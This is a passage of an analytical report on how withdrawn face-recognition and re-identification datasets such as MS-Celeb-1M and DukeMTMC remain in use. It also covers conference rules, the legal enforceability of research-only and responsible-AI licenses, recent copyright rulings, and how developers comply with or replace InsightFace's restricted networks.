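Seven years after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, face recognition researchers are still routinely training on cleaned versions of it and working to improve them. *FunFace* (April 2026) trains on two of these versions, MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, which it describes as "commonly used". It also tests on SurvFace, which includes images of some of the Duke students. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) trains on MS1MV2. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) checks MS1MV3 for duplicates, bad crops and people split into two identities, and measures whether fixing them helps. *How Private is Private?* (2026),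 which compares methods for hiding people's identities in pictures, acknowledges that the collection of MS-Celeb-1M "has drawn community scrutiny". It releases its own test data under the same research-only terms as its sources.

Person re-identification papers also continue to use the Duke pictures. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) found that DukeMTMC and Market-1501 were the most widely used datasets in the work it surveyed, and noted that Duke had retracted DukeMTMC. DukeMTMC-ReID was one of nine test sets in *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), one of three in *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) and one of two in *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026).

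Some researchers use the withdrawn pictures and add a disclaimer. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) says the Duke dataset serves "strictly for academic research", which doesn't address the reason for the withdrawal. Duke's license had always barred commercial use, and the dataset was withdrawn because of how the team had filmed people and released the data. *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) notes that the dataset "is not public" but reports results on it. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports tests on three Duke-derived datasets, explains that their creators had abandoned them over privacy, and promises not to release the related code or trained weights. If the researchers kept that promise, the withdrawal prevented one more set of weights from spreading.

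Other papers left the data out. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) excluded DukeMTMC-ReID because of privacy concerns. It also excluded MSMT17, a larger dataset that had disappeared from its original website for reasons the researchers couldn't discover. Several of the 2026 papers treat MSMT17 as a standard dataset, including *ANFI* (2026), which uses five test sets, none of them from Duke. Without an explanation for the disappearance, researchers evidently had to guess whether to keep using MSMT17, and they reached different conclusions.

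The notes and apologies in these examples mostly concern DukeMTMC. That may be because Duke admitted a breach of research rules, while Microsoft said only that a contest had ended. A handful of papers is weak evidence for this explanation, though.

### What conferences require

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had no written rule on withdrawn datasets when it received a paper that reported results on DukeMTMC. All four reviewers liked the paper, but the conference asked for a separate ethics review. One of the ethics reviewers wrote that other people's uncritical use of the dataset "does not make it appropriate". In its published decision, NeurIPS accepted the paper on the condition that the researchers remove all the Duke results, make clear that nobody should use the dataset any longer, and reproduce their contributions on other data. They met the conditions and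 the paper appeared. The withdrawal kept the Duke results out of the published paper, and the researchers could comply fairly easily because other datasets were available.

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, 2023). Under the code, researchers should no longer use datasets that the original author has taken down, except "for the purposes of audit or critical assessment". The conference keeps a list of such datasets and reserves the right to reject papers that violate the code.

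CVPR now discourages the use of withdrawn datasets but does not ban it. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* first addressed them in November 2021, and its 2023 ethics page states that DukeMTMC-ReID "should not be used in CVPR submissions". The 2026 guidelines name both DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M, but tell reviewers that using a withdrawn dataset is "not in itself grounds for rejection". Reviewers should flag the paper to the chairs and consider whether its authors had a compelling reason to use the dataset and whether they could have used other data. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a companion page for authors, recommends leaving the dataset out but accepts that an author may occasionally need it for a fair comparison.

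CVPR's most useful rule is probably that reviewers may not require authors to compare their method on a withdrawn dataset. Researchers kept using DukeMTMC-ReID for so long partly because reviewers could ask for the missing scores if a paper left it out, and the rule removes that reason, which was one of the main ones.

Both conferences' rules leave gaps. A researcher could argue that MS1MV3 is not a withdrawn dataset, since its creators never took it down. CVPR's example suggests that derivatives do count, because DukeMTMC-ReID is itself one. Neither rule mentions trained weights, so a paper that starts from a network trained on MS-Celeb-1M may not be flagged. CVPR reviewers send their flags to the chairs, and outsiders can't easily tell how often they do so or what happens next.

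The rules also depend on whether a dataset's creator has withdrawn it, not on how the data was collected. CVPR encourages authors to check whether people in an existing dataset gave their consent, but doesn't require it. Market-1501, which researchers often use alongside or instead of the Duke pictures, comes from six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University in Beijing. A researcher who replaces the Duke pictures with Market-1501 complies with CVPR's rules but is still training on students walking across a campus.

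Creators could, with little effort, make it much clearer that a withdrawn dataset should not be used. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there is no standard procedure for withdrawal, and that creators often withdraw a dataset without giving a reason or telling people not to use it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls datasets that keep circulating after withdrawal "zombie datasets". Peng and colleagues compare them with retracted scientific articles, which researchers continue to cite partly because many copies don't mention the retraction.

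On the whole, the withdrawals had more effect as a signal than by making the data harder to get. Some researchers changed what they did, and conferences could check whether a dataset's creators had taken it down instead of debating the ethics of each paper. But the signal reaches people through their need to publish. A conference can refuse papers from companies such as SenseTime and Megvii, but no reviewer examines their products. Peng and colleagues didn't study use outside published research, and there is no public case of a vendor or police force delaying or changing a system because Microsoft, Duke or Stanford had withdrawn a dataset.

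### The loss of evidence

Withdrawal can also remove data that researchers need to study the harm. Peng and colleagues cite the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who object to "inaccessible or disappearing datasets" because they think people must be able to study data that shaped systems in everyday use. Dulhanty and Wong, for example, needed a list of the people in the training set and a network trained on it to find that inclusion makes people easier to identify. They explained why they used a dataset that Microsoft had withdrawn, which they could get only because Imperial College London still offered a version. Harvey also needed Microsoft's list of names to search for journalists. If every copy had vanished in 2019, the people in MS-Celeb-1M would have had no way to find out they were in it.

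Records of a dataset's use can also disappear after it is withdrawn. Harvey noticed that, after Brainwash went offline, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar no longer linked the dataset's paper to the two papers from the Chinese military university. He calls this censorship, but the reason is unknown and could be a technical fault. Others could no longer retrace that part of his investigation in the same way.

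This objection is stronger for DukeMTMC and Brainwash than for MS-Celeb-1M, which anyone can still download. It also mostly concerns how creators withdraw data. Microsoft could have closed the download and left the license, a description of the dataset and its reasons for the withdrawal online. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* proposes keeping a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with its original documentation and a report on why the creators took it down.

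The NeurIPS code permits researchers to use withdrawn data for audits, but an auditor without an old copy has to rely on a torrent. A university could instead keep the files and review each request for access, as Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier datasets in general. Auditors would then have a lawful source, and the university would know who held a copy. The drawback for the people in the pictures is that the university would go on storing their faces, which it had no permission to publish.

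## Whether the terms can be enforced in court

A university that withdraws a dataset stops only future downloads. To stop someone who already has the files from using them, it has to persuade that person or go to court. A court will help only if the terms have legal force, which is the third of the five conditions. Licensors can rely on copyright or contract, and the difference matters most when the user got the files from someone else.

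Copyright gives the owner of a work control over who copies, adapts and distributes it. It binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the owner, so a vendor that copies a file from a torrent site without permission still infringes the copyright. But the licensor must own a copyright in what the vendor copied.

A contract requires only an agreement, but it doesn't bind anyone outside that agreement. Suppose a university offers a face recognition network for research only. A start-up accepts the terms, downloads the weights and sells a product containing them to a police force. The university can sue the start-up for breach of contract, but it would need a copyright to sue the police force, with which it has no contract. If the start-up had instead taken the weights from a GitHub user who posted them without the terms, the university would have no contract with the start-up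 either.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

The most thorough case against AI license terms comes from Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley a law professor at Stanford. They write about generative AI and US law, but most of their argument also applies to perception models. It has three premises:

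1. Weights probably have no copyright, so a licensor can't sue for infringement.
2. Contract claims reach only people who agreed to the terms, and federal copyright law may override those claims anyway.
3. A licensor who gets past these obstacles will still struggle to show damages.

The first premise rests on two rules. One is that US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office refuses to register material whose expressive elements a machine determined. In 2023 it compared a person who prompts an image generator to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, because engineers choose the data and the method while an automated process sets the individual weights. The other rule is that copyright doesn't cover a process or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into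 outputs.

A face recognition network fits this description well. Its engineers choose the training photographs and the rule that moves embeddings of the same person closer together, but nobody chooses the individual values of its millions of weights.

The best argument that copyright covers model weights is that US courts already protect files people can't read. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court held that copyright covers a program in machine code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Someone who downloads weights also copies the whole file rather than just imitating what it does. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no such source text. The distinction is sensible, but a judge could still find enough human choice in a carefully curated model to protect its weights.

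Copyright in code or datasets helps licensors less. It probably protects the code that runs a model, but a vendor can load the same weights with other programs. It can also protect a dataset as a compilation if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively. The Supreme Court refused this protection to a telephone directory, and a team that kept every usable face in a photo collection also made few creative choices. Choosing 100,000 celebrities may be more creative, but the copyright would cover only the selection, not the photographs.

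The EU and the UK have a separate database right that protects investment in collecting data. The United States has no equivalent, and only database makers based in Europe can hold the European right. Oxford could try to claim it for VGGFace2, but the University of Washington could not claim it for MegaFace.

### Conditions and promises

The most encouraging precedent for licensors involves open-source software. Robert Jacobsen wrote software for model railroads and gave it away under a license that required users to credit him and note any changes. A company run by Matthew Katzer used some of his files in a commercial product without doing either. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement even though the software was free.

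A license can contain both conditions and promises. A condition limits the permission itself, so if a license says "You may copy this provided that you credit me", copying without credit is infringement. "You may copy this, and you agree not to use it on Sundays" gives permission and adds a promise. Breaking that promise is a breach of contract, which again raises the question of who agreed to which terms. Henderson and Lemley note that US courts enforce a term through copyright only if it is tied to the rights that copyright grants. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a court treated the rule against automated players in World of Warcraft as a promise, because cheating at a game is not copyright infringement.

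This distinction divides the terms of a responsible AI license. The duty to pass on the restrictions concerns distribution, which copyright covers, so if weights have copyright, a vendor that ships a model without the restrictions probably infringes it. The ban on law enforcement use concerns what happens after a lawful copy exists, and looks more like a promise. A licensor could argue that installing the model on a police server is itself copying, which the license permits only for allowed uses. BigScience's license supports this argument by making the copyright permission subject to all its terms. But Blizzard lost with much the same argument about the copy of its game in a player's computer memory.

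Research-only terms may be easier to enforce. A clause that permits copying "only for" research defines the scope of the permission, and Henderson and Lemley cite noncommercial-use limits as an ordinary example of terms that software developers enforce through copyright. But the licensor must own a copyright to enforce terms this way, and a university that scraped other people's photographs doesn't own the copyright in those photographs.

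### Who agreed, and to what

Where copyright does not apply, a licensor needs a contract to enforce its terms, and US courts make one easy to form online. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they examined, and they write that courts treat such terms as contracts. Henderson and Lemley agree that the requirements for a contract are minimal, but they do not think every notice meets them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that terms bind people who click to accept them, but that merely visiting a website does not bind people to terms posted somewhere on it.

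The MegaFace terms should pass this test, since users had to request access under them. InsightFace's research-only term is harder to enforce when a Python package downloads the weights automatically, because users never click to accept it. Computer-misuse law doesn't solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone with lawful access to a computer system isn't hacking just because they break its rules.

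Agreeing to the terms may not make them enforceable, because contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state law that creates equivalent rights. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the buyer of a consumer database put its telephone listings online commercially, although the terms allowed only noncommercial use. The appeals court enforced the terms even though the listings had no copyright, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. This is probably the most useful US precedent for a university that licenses a face dataset, since the university also holds little copyright in its data and wants to forbid commercial use.

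Other courts have declined to enforce such terms. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the songs, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled in 2022 that copyright law preempted the claim. Judge William Alsup in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social network X wanted to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts that belonged to X's users, and Alsup held that X was trying to create a private copyright system through its terms.

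The table shows how Henderson and Lemley expect three kinds of terms to fare if the user did agree to them.

| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit | Judge Alsup's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Probably enforceable | Probably preempted | Preempted |
| Noncommercial use only | Almost certainly enforceable | Preempted if the forbidden use is copying | In doubt |
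| No harmful uses, such as impersonation | Probably enforceable | Better chance than the other two | In doubt, but public policy may save it |

Like Genius and X, a university with a dataset of Flickr photographs wants to control material that belongs to others. But Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, and said that privacy laws should survive preemption. The terms a research group accepts when it applies for a dataset are somewhere between mass-market terms and a negotiated contract.

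Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce narrow bans on conduct far removed from copying. Two of the seven licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared include such a ban, on "real time" biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. A court would probably find that ban easier to enforce than a general restriction to research use, which regulates almost everything a user might do with the files.

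The contract still binds only the parties who made it. Even in the chain of contracts that a RAIL requires, only the vendor clearly has the right to enforce the last contract against the police force, and it would have to sue its own customer for using the product it sold. A licensor could require every contract in the chain to name the licensor as a beneficiary with its own right to sue, but vendors would have to cooperate.

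### What the licensor has lost

Contract damages are supposed to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If a police force runs a free model in breach of its terms, the university that made the model has lost no money. This is the third of Henderson and Lemley's premises, and it weakens some licensors' claims more than others. InsightFace sells commercial licenses, so a court could start from the fee that a vendor avoided paying, but a university that opposes surveillance on principle has no such fee for a court to use.

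The university could specify in the contract a sum owed for a breach, which courts generally enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm. It could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. Judges grant injunctions when money is an inadequate remedy, so the difficulty of putting a figure on the harm can help the university's case. An injunction would limit deployment more than damages would, because a large vendor could pay damages and keep using the model.

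### Photographs and weights in London and Munich

Photographers own the copyright in their pictures, so they can sue without owning the weights. They have to show that somebody unlawfully copied their pictures or that the weights count as a copy. Two European courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the trial that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It abandoned its claim over training, which also ended its database right claim. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an article that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued the weights were such an article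 because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

In Getty's case against Stability AI, Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an article could be intangible, so a downloaded file could qualify (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she concluded that a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*). Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It disputes the need for an actual copy, and the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, 2026, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

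Suppose a British vendor imports a face network that someone trained abroad on MS1MV3. The High Court's ruling would probably protect the vendor, because a face network stores very little of any picture. A common design has about 65 million weights, which take up roughly 260 megabytes. Divided among the 5.2 million photographs in MS1MV3, that is 50 bytes per photograph, the space needed for about ten words of text. (The average doesn't rule out that the network memorized a few pictures in more detail.)

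If Getty wins its appeal, photographers could argue that the same network is an infringing copy because of how it was made. The vendor's knowledge would then matter. A research-only notice on the weights would give the vendor a reason to suspect a problem, while an MIT license that a developer had carelessly attached would help the vendor argue that it did not know. The license could therefore affect the case even though the photographers did not write it.

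In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The regional court ruled for GEMA on November 11, finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's weights (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court found that how the memorization worked didn't matter. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court also ordered disclosure and left damages to be decided later. The case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court.

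The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two courts as contradicting each other. They do differ in tone, but they also ruled on different facts. The London judge described a model that stored no works, while the Munich case involved a model that output lyrics in response to simple prompts. A face network is much closer to the London case because it returns an embedding, and no prompt makes it return a training photograph. A researcher might reconstruct a recognizable face from the weights, but a photographer would have to show that the result reproduced the original picture and was not just a likeness of the same person.

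The Munich court's view of training could apply more widely. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied it to assembling the training data but not to training the model. It is unclear whether this would hold for a network that memorizes nothing. Where the exception does apply to commercial developers, copyright owners can opt out, but for online material the opt-out must be machine-readable. A research-only notice on a dataset's download page might not be enough, and the university that wrote it doesn't own the photographs.

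In another European case, about Google's chatbot Gemini, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would be little help against a system that outputs a list of numbers or a name.

### Photographers against face recognition companies

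*Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* (Levendowski, 2022) argues that copyright could curb face surveillance without waiting for new legislation, since companies build it on unauthorized copies of photographs. The main obstacle is the US fair use rule. Some face recognition companies call themselves search engines, which courts have often protected. Levendowski replies that these companies are more like private subscription services, and that scraping profile pictures damages a growing market for licensed training photographs.

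The copyright argument is strongest against companies that keep the pictures. Clearview AI shows its customers the photographs that match a face, so it needs copies of them, and a court would not have to decide whether the network's weights are also a copy. Many profile pictures are selfies, whose copyright normally belongs to the person who took them, so the people under surveillance could sue themselves.

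Recent rulings on fair use partly support Levendowski's argument. On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). But Ross was a former rival of Thomson Reuters (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026), while Clearview AI doesn't compete with photographers for customers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books, the judge called market substitution the most important factor and ruled that the writers had not proved any harm, according to Taylor Wessing. A photographer would need evidence that somebody pays for pictures like the ones copied.

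Companies with a catalog to license are in a better position to sue than someone with a few dozen photographs on Flickr, because they have much more to sue over. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, which specializes in photographs of cars, has sued three companies over at least 100,000 pictures.

### The record so far

When their article appeared in June 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, over surveillance or any other forbidden use. They didn't survey universities that license face datasets. Microsoft and Duke responded to reports about their datasets by taking them offline.

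The terms of nearly all open image generators prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent, but many people have used the generators to make them. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this service, under California's unfair competition law, but the companies that made the models did not sue. Meta came closer to suing in 2023, when it sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama language model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. Providers of hosted models have closed accounts, which doesn't require a lawsuit.

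In the cases that Getty, GEMA, Thomson Reuters and Evox brought, owners of creative works sued companies that had trained models on those works. None of the cases concerned a licensor's ban on a particular use.

Henderson and Lemley think model makers have probably stayed out of court because their legal position is weak. Their evidence could also mean that the licensors with a claim had little to gain by suing. Software developers do enforce their licenses in court despite the same problems with cost and distant users, but they often have a commercial interest in the outcome.

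Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. California has combined legislation with license terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires makers of generative AI to oblige licensees, by contract, to preserve hidden labels in the content their systems produce. A maker that learns of a breach must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. Even so, Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will have much incentive to comply. The act doesn't cover surveillance, but a legislature could use the same design for it.

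### Why each possible claimant stays out of court

A university has a contract with the people who requested its dataset, but it usually doesn't own the copyright in the photographs. A lawsuit would cost it money and might recover little. The university would also have to explain in public why it was entitled to distribute millions of strangers' pictures. Lawyers for the university that released MegaFace apparently anticipated this problem, since the dataset's terms require users to defend the university against copyright claims.

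A large AI company has a different worry about suing. It probably trained its own models on scraped material, in some cases against the wishes of the websites. If it persuades a court that online terms bind everyone who uses a model, those websites can use the precedent against it. If it loses, it weakens its own terms. InsightFace doesn't face quite the same problem, because it sells licenses to the models it restricts, but it would sue over an unpaid fee, not over surveillance.

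A photographer may never learn that a picture was in a training set. In the United States, a copyright owner who didn't register the picture in time generally has to prove an actual loss. Such an owner generally can't claim statutory damages, the fixed sums that make small copyright cases worth bringing. People who appear in a photograph but didn't take it have no copyright or contract to rely on, although biometric privacy laws may give them a claim.

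Anyone suing would also have to find out about the breach. If a vendor uses a face network unchanged, the original developer could run the same pairs of pictures through both systems and compare the scores, if the vendor's product displays them. Henderson and Lemley cite research on hidden signatures that help owners of embedding models recognize copies. A vendor that trained its own network on a restricted dataset is harder to detect.

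The gap that Dulhanty and Wong measured between people in the training set (79.7 percent) and other people (75.7 percent) suggests one way to do it. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would need this many searches in each group:

7.84 × (0.797 × 0.203 + 0.757 × 0.243) ÷ 0.0398² ≈ 1,700

The 7.84 is the standard factor for those two error rates. The formula assumes independent searches, so repeated searches for the same person would add less evidence. Someone with an account could run the test, but outsiders can't run 3,400 searches on a police system. A positive result also wouldn't identify the dataset, since most of the people in MS1MV3 seem to reappear in WebFace42M.

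Courts can order a defendant to disclose its training data, but a claimant needs some evidence before they will do so. Getty had lawyers, a well-known defendant and years to prepare, and still couldn't show that any training had taken place in Britain.

### When the user is a government

Surveillance clauses are mostly aimed at police forces and ministries, which are difficult to sue. Under US law, a copyright owner can claim money from the federal government in a special court but can't get an injunction, so an agency could keep using a model and pay for it. The same rule protects contractors who copy a work with the government's authorization. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that states are immune from copyright damages unless they consent. City and county police don't have that immunity.

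Contract claims can also fail because an officer who clicks "accept" on a download page usually has no authority to bind a federal agency. German copyright law allows public authorities to copy portraits for public safety without the photographer's permission. If the University of Washington wanted to sue the Turkish police in US courts over MegaFace, it would first have to overcome Turkey's immunity as a foreign state.

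A licensor that wants to stop a government deployment would therefore do better to sue the private vendor, at least before the vendor delivers the system. Vendors don't share most of these immunities, are more likely to have accepted the terms, and need to be able to promise customers uninterrupted service.

### Threats without lawsuits

Henderson and Lemley expect some companies to comply with doubtful terms rather than fight a long lawsuit they would probably win, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that the law wouldn't uphold. Newman and Sawicki similarly report that clauses in consumer contracts can still intimidate people after lawmakers have declared the clauses void.

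This effect gives some support to McDuff and colleagues, who see licenses as a stopgap until governments regulate AI. They argue that developers know a particular model's limits better than a legislator could, and that some developers will want stricter rules than the law provides. A clause may serve these purposes if a vendor's lawyers consider it a risk.

But Henderson and Lemley worry, as LLM-jp-4's developers do, that such terms mostly deter careful people, in this case safety researchers. A clause against law enforcement use, for example, could deter an academic who wants to test a police system for racial bias and isn't sure whether the clause forbids the test.

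## Who complies, and what they use instead

Companies that obey a license don't show up in court records, but developers often ask in public what a license allows. Many ask about InsightFace, whose Python package for face analysis has more than 20 million downloads by the project's own count.

### Free code and paid networks

InsightFace's code is free for everyone, but companies need a separate license to use its trained networks, as InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* explains. The code can't recognize faces without a trained network, so a company that wants to comply without paying has to train its own or find one elsewhere.

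The networks come in packs, such as buffalo_l, which combines a face detector with a network that computes embeddings of 512 numbers. InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing* offers commercial rights, for a single product or a whole company, to the packs that researchers download for free. It also offers more accurate networks that InsightFace doesn't publish. Its suggested uses include large-scale face search. InsightFace also sells body re-identification for when a face match isn't available.

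InsightFace describes how to license its networks in an article for corporate buyers. The customer explains its purpose and expected volume, can test the networks on its own photographs, and then negotiates a contract that covers acceptable use. InsightFace could therefore turn away a vendor that sells to police forces. The article does not list any uses the company refuses or give prices.

### A ban and a price

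InsightFace's research-only term bars a surveillance vendor from putting the free download into a product, but the vendor can buy the right to use the same file. If a responsible AI license prohibits law enforcement use, the vendor can't buy that right unless the licensor agrees to an exception. A university's research-only term on a face dataset is probably closer to a ban too, since few universities have an office that sells exceptions.

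For a deployer that obeys the license terms, a ban is stricter than a fee only when buying a license would be cheaper than switching to another network. A deployer that can buy a license will choose the cheaper option, while one facing a ban has to switch. The cost of switching includes whatever the deployer loses if the other network is worse. If a license costs $50,000 and switching costs $20,000 (both numbers are invented), the deployer switches in either case and pays $20,000. Neither a ban nor a fee prevents the deployment unless the cost is more than the deployment is worth to the deployer.

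A price may even help surveillance along, since InsightFace can presumably spend the fees on better networks.

### What developers do about the term

Most of the developers in these threads work on image generators that use InsightFace's embeddings to reproduce a particular person's face in new pictures. None of them mentions surveillance. The threads are evidence of how developers treat the license term, but only indirect evidence of how a surveillance vendor would.

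Some developers ask for permission. In *Commercial Licensing*, gedasv asked ByteDance about commercial use of its image generator InfiniteYou, saying that licenses from InsightFace and the maker of the underlying image model were already in place. A ByteDance employee promised to check with the legal team and later answered that commercial use wasn't possible because of "data, policy, and license issues".

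The developer of ELTAVYR, an image service that had not yet launched, made two requests for permission to use restricted models commercially. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, the developer planned to buy a license from InsightFace and asked whether it would also cover a second model that depends on InsightFace's networks. If not, the developer asked whether ELTAVYR could train new weights from scratch with commercially licensed models and data. *Request for commercial pilot or licensing update for InfiniteYou* asked ByteDance for a license, a pilot program or at least a place on a waiting list. The developer made these requests even though ELTAVYR had no revenue and planned to run everything on its own servers, where outsiders would have had trouble seeing which weights it used.

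Others look for a different network. In *Unfortunately, this is non commercial usage only and cannot be Apache 2.0*, ostris objected that the image model InstantID relied on InsightFace. InstantID's developers agreed and said they planned to train on face networks that allow commercial use. Users then kept asking when the new version would arrive. In *Face recognition without using Insightface models?*, on a forum for Hailo's AI chips, M_S wanted a network for a commercial product. The first reply recommended two ArcFace networks from Hailo's own collection, but M_S pointed out that these came from InsightFace and had the same restriction.

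A third response is to pass the restriction on. In *Why non-commercial license?*, spawn99 asked about the terms of a face model, and the model's owner answered that it used InsightFace's non-commercial network.

Participants in the InstantID thread also argued about whether the term binds anyone. One doubted that InsightFace could control what people train on its network's output, since artists had been unable to stop companies from training on their pictures. The developer ostris disagreed, and added that if the restriction didn't carry over, someone could train an MIT-licensed copy of InsightFace's network "tomorrow". ostris disliked the term and apparently knew how to get around it, but held back because of a belief about the law that no court has confirmed. Henderson and Lemley expect doubtful terms to deter people in this way.

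The threads prove that some developers comply, but they can't show how common compliance is, because people who ignore a license don't usually start a thread about it. In the GitHub audits, many developers never mentioned licensing.

### Who has something to lose

How much a license deters depends on what the deployer risks by ignoring it, and the evidence gets thinner as the risk falls.

Large listed companies have the most to lose from breaking a license because they have enough money to be worth suing. They also have lawyers who read licenses. NVIDIA, for example, restricted a model to non-commercial use because of the data behind it. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft, after withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M, made a new face dataset called DigiFace-1M from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented. Microsoft has also refused since June 2020 to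 sell face recognition to US police departments, though no license required this. These examples don't show a listed surveillance vendor giving up a restricted file. Such a vendor would probably avoid files that a customer's lawyers could object to, but this is an inference. Large listed vendors are also the ones best able to do without those files.

The evidence on start-ups is mixed. ELTAVYR and M_S took the term seriously before they had a product to sell, while many small projects on GitHub drop it. A start-up's risk probably rises when it looks for investors or a large customer, because both may check its licenses. If so, the term will often affect start-ups late, when they have to replace a network they already use.

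There seems to be no public record of a police force turning down a system because of a model's license. Forces mostly buy finished products, so they may never see the license. There is better evidence on how police can respond to laws. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that departments can get around rules on face recognition with Track, a tool from the company Veritone that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Most of these laws cover biometric data, which Track doesn't use. By analogy, a force that wouldn't break a license might still look for a tool that the license doesn't cover, though forces probably take laws more seriously than licenses.

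Foreign security agencies have the least to fear from a license because a licensor would have trouble suing them. There is no known case of such an agency giving up a model over a license, but this is weak evidence because the agency wouldn't announce it. A license probably has little effect on these agencies if they can get the weights.

Some state bodies seem to care where face data comes from. The Luxembourg Army funded *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026), a study of whether synthetic face datasets reveal the identities of real people, and a researcher at Belgium's Royal Military Academy co-wrote *Beyond Real Faces*. This shows only an interest in synthetic faces. Neither army is known to have deployed anything trained on them.

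### Free networks with permissive licenses

The easiest substitute for a restricted network is another free one. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, offers both kinds in its *face-detect-gguf*, which contains three InsightFace packs marked as research-only and a fourth pack, under the Apache 2.0 license, with a detector called YuNet and a recognizer called SFace. A table in LocalAI's documentation includes InsightFace's restriction, which few repackagers keep visible, and tells commercial users to pick YuNet and SFace. The Apache option is about 40 megabytes, against 326 for the version with buffalo_l, and its embeddings have 128 numbers instead of 512. It is probably less accurate, though size alone doesn't prove that.

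AuraFace is closer to a direct replacement. The company fal released it in August 2024 as a version of ArcFace for commercial use. *Introducing AuraFace* (2024) attributes ArcFace's restriction to its training data. AuraFace runs through InsightFace's free code. In fal's example, the developer downloads the weights and uses the model name "auraface" instead of "buffalo_l", the name in InsightFace's example. *AuraFace-v1 GGUF*, a repackaged copy, calls it a "drop-in replacement" because its embeddings also have 512 numbers. This is slightly overstated, because two networks arrange faces differently even when their embeddings have the same length, so the user has to recompute the gallery and choose a new threshold. Recomputing a watchlist the size of the one in Ilford (16,843 people) takes under three minutes at 100 faces a second, but testing a new threshold takes longer.

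It is hard to check whether AuraFace was trained on restricted photographs. fal describes the training data as "commercially and publicly available" but hasn't disclosed what it is, according to *librefacerec-l*, another repackaged copy. The Apache license will satisfy a developer who only needs one on file, but it may not satisfy a careful lawyer.

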